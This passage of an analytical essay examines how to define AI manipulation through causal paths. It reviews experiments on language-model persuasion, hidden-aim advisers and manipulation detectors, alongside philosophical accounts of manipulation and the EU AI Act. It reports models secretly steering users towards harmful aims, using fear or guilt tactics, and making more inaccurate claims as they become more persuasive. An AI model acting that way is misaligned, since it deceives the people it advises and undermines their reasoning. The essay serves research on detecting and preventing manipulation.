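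Suppose a fund gained 12 per cent last year after losing money in each of the four years before. The adviser mentions only the gain, and the client joins because she wrongly thinks the fund usually makes money. She wouldn't have joined if she had seen the whole record. The adviser has that record and doesn't share her belief. It would have been willing to show her everything if she had been certain to join anyway, so it intended her decision. The definition counts this as deception even though everything the adviser said was true.

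The definition of deception doesn't cover Anna if her view on abortion is correct, because Bob then ends up with a true belief. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot is a harder case. It picks facts to validate the user, regardless of whether she gets vaccinated. It would have picked the same facts even if she was going to skip her appointment anyway, so it didn't intend that decision and didn't deceive her about vaccines with respect to it. An indifferent speaker can meet the condition of not believing the claim, but to count as deceptive it must also intend the decision that the modeller has put in the graph.

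The prosecutor example raises the reverse problem, because the definition seems to count the judge as deceived when she has made no mistake about the evidence. When she convicts an innocent man, she acts as she would have if she had observed his guilt, and she would have acquitted him if she had observed his innocence. By the behavioural test, she falsely believes that he is guilty, although she would put the chance at exactly 50 per cent. The prosecutor intended the conviction and, having first put the chance of guilt at 30 per cent, presumably doesn't believe the man is guilty. A designer could avoid this problem by measuring the judge's degree of belief, but would then have to decide how far from the truth a belief must be to count as false.

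### Rewarding agreement or accuracy

The numbers from the prosecutor example show how the choice of reward affects an adviser on an approved path. In this version, the savings plan suits 30 of every 100 clients, and each client joins if she thinks the chance that it suits her is at least 50%. The adviser can keep quiet, use a questionnaire that accurately identifies which clients the plan suits, or use one that gives a positive result for all of those clients and for 3/7 of the others. Clients know how each questionnaire works.

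| Adviser's policy | Clients who join | Clients who decide correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 70 |
| Decisive questionnaire | 30 | 100 |
| Questionnaire tuned for sign-ups | 60 | 70 |

An adviser rewarded for sign-ups chooses the tuned questionnaire. Holding the client's fear at its baseline doesn't change that choice, because fear plays no part in these figures. The label may even strengthen the adviser's incentive to tune the evidence. If frightening clients no longer raises the score, the adviser can raise it only by finding the questions, facts and causal stories that bring the most people over the threshold, and a more capable adviser will be better at finding them.

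An adviser rewarded for correct decisions chooses the decisive questionnaire, and has no reason to leave out last year's losses unless knowing about them would make the client decide worse. In that case it has the same reason as Anna to keep quiet, so even a reward for accuracy can favour rational manipulation. The firm also has to find out which decisions were correct, and it can't rely on the clients' ratings, because the adviser can influence those too.

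## What experiments show about separate routes of influence

The savings adviser's scores came from a formula that specified how much a client's understanding and her alarm each affect her decision. For real clients, the firm would have to estimate those effects by experiment, but most persuasion experiments measure only the combined effect of everything in a message.

### What a randomised message can show

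Suppose the firm sends a letter to half its clients, chosen at random. The first page shows a destitute pensioner and the second lists the plan's fees. Of the clients who get the letter, 50 per cent join the plan, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The letter's total effect, through all routes combined, is therefore 30 percentage points.

The firm then quizzes the clients who got the letter. Half of them know the fees, and 80 per cent of that half join, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Knowing the fees may have persuaded them, but the results would be the same if the picture had frightened half the clients and made them both readier to join and curious enough to turn the page. The firm can't tell which happened, because it randomly chose who got the letter but not who read the second page. To treat knowledge of the fees as the mediator, the firm has to assume that nothing else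 affected both what clients learned and whether they joined.

A better experiment blocks one route at a time. The firm could send some clients only the fees and others only the picture. If only the fees affect whether clients join, 50 per cent of the first group will join and 20 per cent of the second. If only the picture does, the figures will be reversed. This design is still imperfect, because removing a page can change more than one thing. For example, a letter about a savings plan that never mentions fees may look evasive.

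### Removing the facts from a conversation

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Some psychologists argue that people hold these beliefs because they meet psychological needs, in which case facts should hardly change them. In the experiment, 2,190 believers discussed their theories with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each person evidence tailored to their theory. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later. However, this is the total effect of the conversations, and people may also have been persuaded because the model was patient or because they trusted a machine to be impartial.

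*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, comes close to the experiment with the two-page letter. It compared eight versions of the conversation. Belief still fell when GPT-4 offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, but the effect disappeared when it tried to persuade without counterevidence. The effect survived every other change, including when the model was concise, when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, and when the researchers asked them to debate it.

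This is the best evidence I know of that the path from evidence to belief can be separated from other influences in real people, and it supports approving that path. But with eight versions, each had only about 160 people if the groups were equal, so the study could have missed a small effect from the version without facts. That version also tested only GPT-4's attempts to persuade without evidence, and a more skilled manipulator might do better. Evidence is also unusually relevant to a conspiracy theory because the theory is a claim about what happened, whereas a client who signs because she is frightened may not have changed any belief of that kind.

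The follow-up also found that reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator of belief change, and that people who felt persuaded mostly credited the evidence. I put less weight on these findings than on the result of removing the facts, because the first depends on which tactics the model happened to use with whom, and the second depends on people knowing what changed their minds.

Other researchers varied what people believed about the messenger. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied 955 participants and found that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when people took the AI for a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI. So special trust in machines doesn't seem to explain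 the effect.

Trust in the adviser still affects persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. The researchers had told it not to fabricate evidence or deceive. A designer who cut the path through trust would therefore also change how much weight the client gives the adviser's evidence. It is reasonable for that weight to depend on trust when the client can't check the evidence herself.

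### More claims, less accuracy

If evidence persuades people, an AI system should be more persuasive when it offers more of it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement before and after a conversation in which the model argued for a particular stance. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, and providing facts and evidence.

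Of the strategies tested, providing information worked best. A model told to do this shifted opinion by 10.60 percentage points relative to a control group, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals shifted opinion less than that basic instruction did. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

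The researchers then counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.76, although the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models trained by commercial developers.

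This gives some support to labelling the route as evidence, but the study randomised the instruction to provide facts, not the number of claims. The instruction may also make a model sound more authoritative, and people may respond to that.

The claims also became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all the claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it followed the information strategy and 78 per cent when it followed other strategies. The table shows, in percentage points, how persuasion and accuracy shifted under four other changes.

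| Change to the model | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on earlier conversations that persuaded people | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling a model that already uses the information strategy to fabricate | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

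Hackenburg and colleagues say their results fit two explanations equally well. False claims may persuade better than true ones, as the first and third rows might suggest, or inaccuracy may be a by-product of making more claims. The last row favours the by-product explanation, since asking the model to fabricate made it less accurate but not more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

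The by-product explanation is hardly reassuring for a designer who has approved the path through evidence. An adviser trained to persuade along that path would learn to make many claims, and more of them would be false even if their being false didn't help it persuade.

### Slowing the AI down

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that directly limited the flow of information. It compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI shifted opinions on UK policy by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did and by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching them afterwards with the AI that had beaten them didn't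 significantly improve their results.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers made some of the AI models write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. With these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of −1.7 to 1.6 points.

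This comes close to blocking a route, but the limit affected more than information. On 0–100 scales, participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood each fell by between 6 and 7 points. A less pleasant conversation may therefore explain some of the lost persuasion.

The waiting also gave participants time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate and answer them. If so, part of the unrestricted AI's advantage came from giving people less chance to reason about what it said, and a designer who wanted to protect deliberation would object to that part.

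The researchers offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits the listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the two-route model, the last is a peripheral cue. The same number of claims could therefore influence people through a path the designer has approved or one she hasn't.

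Persuasion tends to fade faster when people have thought about it less, so how long an effect lasts might indicate how much thought was behind it. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving 14 per cent of the AI's effect and 5 per cent of the humans'. This is some evidence that people had not merely given in to a flood of text, though the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

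Whichever explanation is right, participants weren't good at checking what they heard. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as closely related to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work in which AI models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. If rational persuasion requires evidence that the person can assess, a causal path through claims doesn't guarantee it, even when the claims themselves persuade her.

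### Changing minds and getting signatures

The savings firm pays its adviser for signatures, and an experiment on beliefs can't show what makes people sign. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions. Anyone who agreed had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two studies, compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and by 19.7 points in the second.

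The second study compared eight strategies. Providing information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, though still by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and starting with small commitments and building up raised it by 20.6. A strategy that combined everything raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

The effects on attitudes and on signing were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Attitudes changed more in conditions where people said they had learned more, but those conditions didn't produce more signatures. The AI mostly changed the attitudes of people who didn't support the cause, and mostly got signatures from people who already did.

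These results count against the simplest graph of the savings adviser, in which everything the adviser says affects the client's decision only through her beliefs. Some influence seems to go from the message to the action without changing her view of the plan. This evidence would be stronger with more conditions, since a moderate correlation could go undetected with only 8 or 15.

A route of influence that leaves belief unchanged is not necessarily manipulative. Few people would call it manipulation to help a willing client plan when to fill in the forms. Building up small commitments until she finds it awkward to refuse is more suspect. Both methods worked in the petition experiment, but the difference between 21.2 and 20.6 does not show which is legitimate.

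Asking people which route persuaded them doesn't help much either. In a related experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI model asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person. Participants then answered 14 questions about seven ways their partner might have persuaded them, including emotion, anticipated regret and information about what a donation achieves. They rated the AI higher on all 14. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the higher ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

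### Manipulative tactics and their effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured manipulative tactics separately from their effect, whereas the evidence so far concerns only how much an AI persuades. In the study, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either read cards arguing for one side or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them to one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use particular manipulative tactics, and gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

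Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and disparaging outsiders. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of replies from the other. The researchers measured the effect by recording whether participants changed their views and whether they did things like agree to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus.

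In public policy, both versions had more effect than the cards on three of the four outcomes. The version instructed to manipulate had no more effect than the other, although it used manipulative tactics over three times as often. In other areas, the instruction did make a difference. It strengthened more people's existing views about investments and led more people to switch their preferred supplement.

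Individual tactics weren't consistently linked to success either. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on their surroundings or disparaged outsiders. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested. The model chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

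The lack of a match gives designers reason to doubt that they can find unapproved influence by counting manipulative phrases. The path-specific objective doesn't penalise an attempt to frighten a client, whether or not it works. Akbulut and colleagues, however, count the attempt itself as a harm because it doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate. What counts as an attempt depends on their list of tactics, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the line between manipulation and legitimate influence contentious.

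Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, looked for the same match in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o about topics such as loneliness, investing or privacy. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the person depend on it or spend more. In others its hidden aim was good for the person, or it had no hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

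The researchers then ran detection prompts from four earlier projects on the transcripts. Scores from prompts for detecting deception, manipulation or unethical strategies did not correlate significantly with the size of the belief change (correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.04). Only a general persuasiveness rating was related to it, and weakly (0.137). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors because it ignored the direction of the change. A manipulative reply that drove someone away from the model's aim would count the same as one that succeeded.

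AI models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the new belief directly, with correlations of about 0.4 between predicted and actual change. They still misjudged the average change, a rise of 3.3 points. Without information about the participants, GPT-4o predicted 2.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 5.5 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1. A firm might use such predictions to estimate an adviser's total effect on clients, but they don't divide that effect among paths, so a large predicted change could come from a clear explanation of the fees or from a frightening story.

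Researchers can also look for a manipulative route by exposing it during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI model with a hidden harmful aim. Some used an interface that highlighted manipulative language, named the tactic and explained the aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's aim than those of people who saw no such warnings.

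This suggests that much of the influence depended on people not recognising it. In *Just the facts*, by contrast, telling people that the AI was trying to change their minds did not reduce its effect. These results don't establish that disclosure stops manipulation but not persuasion through evidence, because the two disclosures were very different. One told people that the AI was trying to persuade them, and the other told them, message by message, that it was working against them. Every adviser in the second experiment also had a harmful aim, so the experiment didn't test whether the same warnings would have made people reject good advice too.

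## Accounts of manipulation as hidden influence or as bypassing reason

When Smith and colleagues exposed an AI adviser's tactics and the aims behind them, people's beliefs moved much less towards those aims. That fits the common idea that manipulation works by being hidden. Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Both ideas describe how an influence reaches a choice, so they are easier to draw as a causal graph than other accounts of manipulation. A designer looking for a principled way to label paths would therefore naturally start with them.

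Philosophers mostly test such accounts on cases, as Jongepier and Klenk (2022) explain in *Online manipulation*. It counts against an account if it leaves out something people plainly call manipulative or includes something they don't. The table applies four accounts to six cases discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some entries are debatable.

| Case | Avoids deliberation | Escapes notice | Conceals its aim | Works by non-rational means | Commonly called manipulative |
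|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal advert, if it worked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guilt trip | No | No | Rarely | Usually | Yes |
| Nagging | No | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Peer pressure | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Graphic smoking warning | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Dressing well for an interview | No | Not usually | No | Yes | No |

### Going around deliberation

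Suppose a message hidden in a film could make someone buy a Coke without her thinking about it at all. The message would bypass her reasoning, and nearly everyone would call it manipulation. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like this power. The philosopher Eric Cave also counts as manipulation influence that works on motives the person isn't conscious of, though he doesn't claim that all manipulation is like this.

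In a graph, literal bypassing is a path from the adviser's action to the client's choice that does not pass through the deliberation node. The designer needs a variable for deliberation and, for Cave's version, another for unconscious motives. To find a bypassing path, she would hold the client's deliberation fixed and check whether changing the adviser's message still changed the choice.

The result depends on what the deliberation variable records. If it records only how many alternatives the client compares, a plain statement of fees could change her choice without changing that number, and the test would classify the statement as bypassing deliberation. If it records everything she considers and how much weight she gives it, even a guilt trip affects her choice through the variable, so the test would not classify it as bypassing.

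The fuller record is closer to what philosophers mean by deliberation, but hardly any everyday manipulation bypasses deliberation in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten ordinary tactics, including exaggeration, emotional blackmail and making someone doubt her own judgement, and concludes that none bypasses deliberation completely. Similarly, a client frightened by the savings adviser's speech usually still thinks about whether to sign, but fear changes what she thinks about. A designer who cut only the arrow from fear to choice, and left the one from fear to deliberation, would still be rewarding the adviser for most of the effect of frightening her.

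### Escaping notice

An influence could instead bypass only a person's *conscious* reasoning, by escaping her attention. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version of this account in 1981, which Noggle (2021) sets out in *Manipulation in Politics*. Ware gives four conditions for A to have manipulated B:

1. A succeeds in changing B's tastes or values, what B chooses, or B's reasons for choosing it.
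2. A restricts or "structures" B's alternatives, for example by withholding information, to make the choice A wants more likely.
3. B doesn't know or doesn't understand how A is affecting the choice.
4. We would normally hold a moral agent in A's position responsible for the results.

The third condition is the distinctive one. A designer can represent it with a variable $W$, which is 1 if the client understands how the adviser is influencing her and 0 if not. The fourth is a moral judgement, so no arrow can represent it. Under the first condition, a failed attempt isn't manipulation.

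Alan Strudler, writing in 2005, requires more than ignorance. On his account, it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour only because she is unaware of the chain. This is a claim about what would happen if she knew. Let $J$ be 1 if the client joins, $a$ the adviser's action and $\bar a$ the default. The influence works when she is unaware,

$$\Pr(J=1\mid do(a,W=0))>\Pr(J=1\mid do(\bar a,W=0)),$$

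but has no effect when she is aware:

$$\Pr(J=1\mid do(a,W=1))=\Pr(J=1\mid do(\bar a,W=1)).$$

Suppose 20 per cent of clients join when the form is blank. If the firm ticks the "join" box in advance, 60 per cent of clients who don't notice the tick join, but still only 20 per cent of those who notice it. The ticked box meets Strudler's condition. Suppose instead that the adviser tells clients how disappointed their children would be if they didn't save. If 60 per cent of clients who don't recognise the guilt trip join, and 55 per cent of those who recognise it, then it doesn't meet the condition, because it works almost as well when clients recognise it.

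In an especially influential 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the person isn't conscious of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. To represent the second condition, the designer needs another variable for how much effort it would take the client to find out. A client can find a fee in the small print in a minute, but she can't easily discover that the adviser tested twenty true facts on people like her and showed her the one most likely to make her sign.

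If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on their reasons, hidden influence undermines it because they cannot reflect on an influence they do not notice. The account of manipulation as hidden influence also covers deception, misdirection and many uses of cognitive biases.

But people often reason well without noticing what influenced them. Sher and McKenzie's participants drew a sensible inference from "half-empty", apparently unaware that the experiment was about the wording. A low value of $W$ would count against that inference. Strudler's version handles this case better, because a frame chosen by a cooperative speaker is still evidence once the listener knows how it works. A client who knew that the adviser always quotes the success rate, however, would have no reason to think better of the plan on hearing it. Strudler's condition can therefore distinguish two uses of the same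 words that follow the same path through belief. It may still count too much as manipulation, since a friend comes to her own surprise party only because she doesn't know about it.

The more familiar objection is that some manipulation is obvious. A teenager who nags for a phone isn't hiding anything, and people usually know when someone is trying to make them feel guilty. Noggle gives the political example of the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater might start a war. Writers on manipulation often treat the advertisement as a paradigm case, even though its appeal to fear is quite open.

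These examples don't contradict Strudler's account, because he offers only a sufficient condition for manipulation. They are a problem for a designer who labels only hidden influence as manipulation, because the adviser would get full credit for any pressure it applied openly.

### Concealing the aim

Perhaps manipulators have to hide only their aim. Someone who knows that another person is trying to influence her but mistakes the purpose may not think to resist. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago influences Othello openly as a friend while planning to destroy him.

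The translation needs a node for the influencer's aim, with an arrow into the message, and another for what the person believes that aim to be:

the adviser's aim → what the adviser says → what the client thinks the adviser wants

The designer would then check how far the client's belief is from the truth. For an AI adviser, the designer can treat the training reward as the aim. If the firm presents the adviser as an impartial guide but rewards it in training for sign-ups, the client is wrong about its aim whatever the adviser says.

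Under this account, the fault isn't the use of fear itself, as it would be if fear were labelled illegitimate. If the firm corrected the client's mistake with one sentence at the top of the screen, the adviser could then frighten her without manipulating her. An honest explanation of fees from an adviser whose commission she didn't know about would be more suspect than frightening her after that correction.

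Nagging and peer pressure are again counterexamples. When teenagers press a friend to smoke, he knows what they want. Gregory Whitfield replies that manipulators need not hide their aim, as long as their methods let them plausibly deny it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may not solve the problem, because it isn't obvious that peer pressure works, or counts as manipulation, only when the people applying it could deny what they want.

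### Influence by non-rational means

The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", forms preferences or adopts goals. On this view, an influence can be manipulative even if the person knowingly considers it while deliberating, as long as it isn't the right sort of thing to deliberate with. The account therefore covers the guilt trip and the Daisy advertisement, and still distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion.

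Each arrow into deliberation in the graph is labelled according to whether it supplies a reason. Labelling the arrows this way requires another measurement of the client and a standard for what counts as a reason, and that standard has to come from outside the graph. The designer of the savings adviser made this kind of judgement when she approved "evidence noticed" and disapproved "feeling".

Graphic smoking warnings counted against that division, and they also count against Raz's account if they work through disgust and add no facts. Dressing well for an interview is a less emotional example. One good suit is weak evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day, so wearing it seems to be a non-rational way to make an impression.

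The candidate's suit also resembles a case that looks much worse, the adviser that always quotes the success rate. If every candidate dresses up, the suit is no evidence about any of them. An interviewer who is impressed anyway makes the same mistake as the adviser's client, and the mistake affects her decision through the same causal path. Few people would blame the candidate, perhaps because interviewers expect candidates to dress up or because the client has more to lose, but neither fact changes the path.

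A defender of the account could use "manipulation" as a neutral word and call the suit and the smoking warning harmless manipulation, but the designer would still have to find out what makes other manipulation harmful. Alternatively, the defender could count some appeals to emotion as rational, but the designer would then have to decide which ones, which is nearly the question she started with. Jason Hanna suggests a narrower definition, at least for some kinds of manipulation, which requires that the non-rational means also make the person's deliberation worse. This definition would not count a warning that helps a smoker appreciate a real danger as manipulation, but to apply it the designer would need a way to measure how well people deliberate.

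Some cases seem to involve no fault in reasoning at all. Noggle discusses an example from Joel Rudinow in which a man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him. The admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him, and half an hour later the police bring him back and suggest admission. Smith has given the police a false belief that he is suicidal. But the officer knows what Smith wants and how he went about getting it, and admits him because there is no longer a viable alternative:

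what Smith does → the officer's situation → deliberation → choice

Noggle calls this situational manipulation, as opposed to the psychological manipulation of the police. A savings firm could do something similar by closing its cheaper plan at midnight just to hurry people. The deadline would be real, and a client who signed at 11 p.m. to meet it might be reasoning well.

These counterexamples would matter less if manipulation had no single defining feature. Jongepier and Klenk leave open that its cases may share only a family resemblance to some clear examples, in which case almost any neat definition will have exceptions. A designer could then use several labels, each covering some of the cases. But Jongepier and Klenk also point out that if no feature is common to all manipulation, there can't be one moral reason against all of it, so the designer would have to justify each label separately.

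### A membrane around the person

A proposal that draws on Andrew Critch's work on boundaries tries to define bypassing without first listing psychological mechanisms. It uses a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside. A bacterium's membrane is roughly a Markov blanket, since chemicals outside affect the interior through the membrane, which has channels that control what comes in.

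For a person, the blanket would include the skin and senses, and also the interpretation that information goes through before it affects her. Call the environment $E$, the membrane $M$ and the person's inner state $V$. Ordinary influence runs

$$E\rightarrow M\rightarrow V,$$

and "irresistible" manipulation is an arrow straight from $E$ to $V$. In terms of information, nothing crosses the blanket if

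$$I(V_{t+1};E_t\mid V_t,M_t)=0.$$

The left side measures how much the current state of the environment would help us predict the person's next inner state, once we know her present inner state and the state of her membrane. It would never be exactly zero in real people, because every membrane leaks a little, so a designer would also need to choose how much leakage to tolerate.

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the path-specific proposal, asked whether this would make all information manipulative, since anything a person takes in alters her brain. The answer was that influence is fine if it comes through channels that the organism controls and could have closed. Everitt accepted that such a definition might be possible but questioned how much it added. He replied that the hard part is defining a membrane variable so that covert information coming through the eyes and ears bypasses it while other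 information goes through it.

The savings adviser's website shows why that is hard. If the membrane is the client's eyes, an image flashed for a hundredth of a second and a table of fees both pass through it, so neither counts as crossing the blanket. If the membrane is what she has consciously interpreted, the flashed image crosses and the fees don't, but a sunny afternoon that puts her in a good mood crosses too. The designer also has to supply a variable for conscious interpretation, which the proposal was meant to avoid. A guilt trip passes through interpretation, so it doesn't cross. The definition can therefore still serve for irresistible manipulation, but it leaves out most ordinary manipulation.

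### The wording of the EU's ban

Legislators have had to choose words for the same distinction. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quote in full, concerns AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". But the ban doesn't depend on the technique alone. It applies only where a whole causal chain is present or in prospect:

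technique → impaired ability to make an informed decision → a decision the person would not otherwise have made → significant harm

The impairment must be appreciable. The distortion of behaviour may be the system's objective or just its effect, and the harm need only be reasonably likely. The European Commission adds that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the distortion, and between the distortion and the harm.

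The Act does not define the three kinds of technique. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include flashing images too briefly to notice and drawing people's attention away from something. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. One example is background sounds that make users anxious. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Nobody has to intend the use of these techniques, and a system may have learned manipulative ones from its training data or from human feedback that such techniques can exploit.

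This wording covers more than hidden influence. According to the Commission, manipulation involves covert techniques "in most cases". *Recital 29*, on the European Commission's website, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. A guilt trip could therefore fall under the ban, but only if it was very hard to resist and the rest of the chain was present.

The Commission says lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided that the system is open about its aims and helps people judge for themselves, so it does not treat emotion as an unapproved route. In one pair of examples, both systems detect customers' emotions. The Commission calls it persuasion when a system does this with customers' knowledge in order to support them, and manipulation when a system does it secretly to find the moment when a customer will accept a higher price.

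Even subliminal influence, the clearest case of bypassing reason, is sometimes lawful. In two of the Commission's examples, the causal arrow goes around deliberation, but the systems can be lawful for other reasons. The Commission considers a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques not to be manipulative if it is transparent and users freely consent. It also places a therapeutic chatbot that subliminally steers people away from smoking outside the ban, because the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm.

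The guidelines aren't binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. Authorities have also had little practice in applying the ban, which took effect in February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5.

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) could well apply if the savings adviser frightens a client into a plan that loses most of her money. If the plan suits her, the ban doesn't apply, however manipulative the speech was, because she suffers no significant harm. EU consumer law has no such threshold, so it might still apply. An objective that holds her fear at its baseline doesn't reward the adviser for frightening her in either case.

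## Accounts of manipulation as trickery, mistake or pressure

Guilt trips are a problem for accounts of manipulation as hidden influence or as bypassing reason. The trickery account is based instead on the state of mind the influence produces. A liar tricks someone into a faulty belief, and on this account a manipulator may also trick someone into a faulty desire or emotion, or into paying attention to the wrong things.

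### The norms that a trick violates

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that people try to make their beliefs, desires and emotions meet certain norms. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of those norms, or fall further short than she already does.

A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only if it is relevant to her situation. Iago often misleads Othello with red herrings, which can be true. A desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Noggle uses a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, they gave him a desire to move without convincing him that he had a reason to.

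Emotions have to meet several norms at once. The beliefs behind them should be true, so Othello's jealousy is faulty because Desdemona has been faithful. The emotion should also be the right kind for the situation. If Mary has to cancel a picnic, Peter may reasonably be sad, but Paul manipulates him if he makes him angry at her instead. An emotion should also draw attention to what matters for the decision at hand. Suppose Jill is anxious because her employer may soon lay people off. If Jack reminds her of this while they are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, to bully her into choosing his, he is manipulating her even though her worry may be justified.

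The philosopher Claudia Mills had proposed a narrower version, in which a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* objects that some manipulators offer no reasons. For example, a homeowner may bake cookies before showing a house because the smell makes buyers keener. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, but doesn't count a bakery putting fresh cookies in an open window to attract passers-by. The difference is that the smell is some reason to want cookies but no reason to want a house.

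In another of Barnhill's pairs, a father spends a weekend making his daughter Janice feel guilty. In one version she has booked a holiday in Brazil, he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels it. In the other she has embezzled money from her employer, he keeps telling her that it was wrong, and she returns the money. Barnhill counts only the first version as manipulation, although guilt changes Janice's mind in both.

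### The same path with and without a fire

These pairs are a problem for anyone who labels paths. A simpler case makes the problem plain. Someone shouts "Fire!" in a theatre and the audience runs out in fear:

the shout → fear → running out

A shout of "Fire!" acts through the same causal path and gets the same response whether or not there is a fire, but only the false alarm is trickery. Suppose a designer scores the shout by whether the audience leaves. If she labels fear delicate, with silence as the default, the shout scores nothing even when the building is burning. If she leaves fear open, a hoax scores as highly as a true warning.

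The label therefore has to depend on whether the fear fits the facts, and a designer can add a variable for that:

the shout → fear → whether the fear fits ← whether there is a fire

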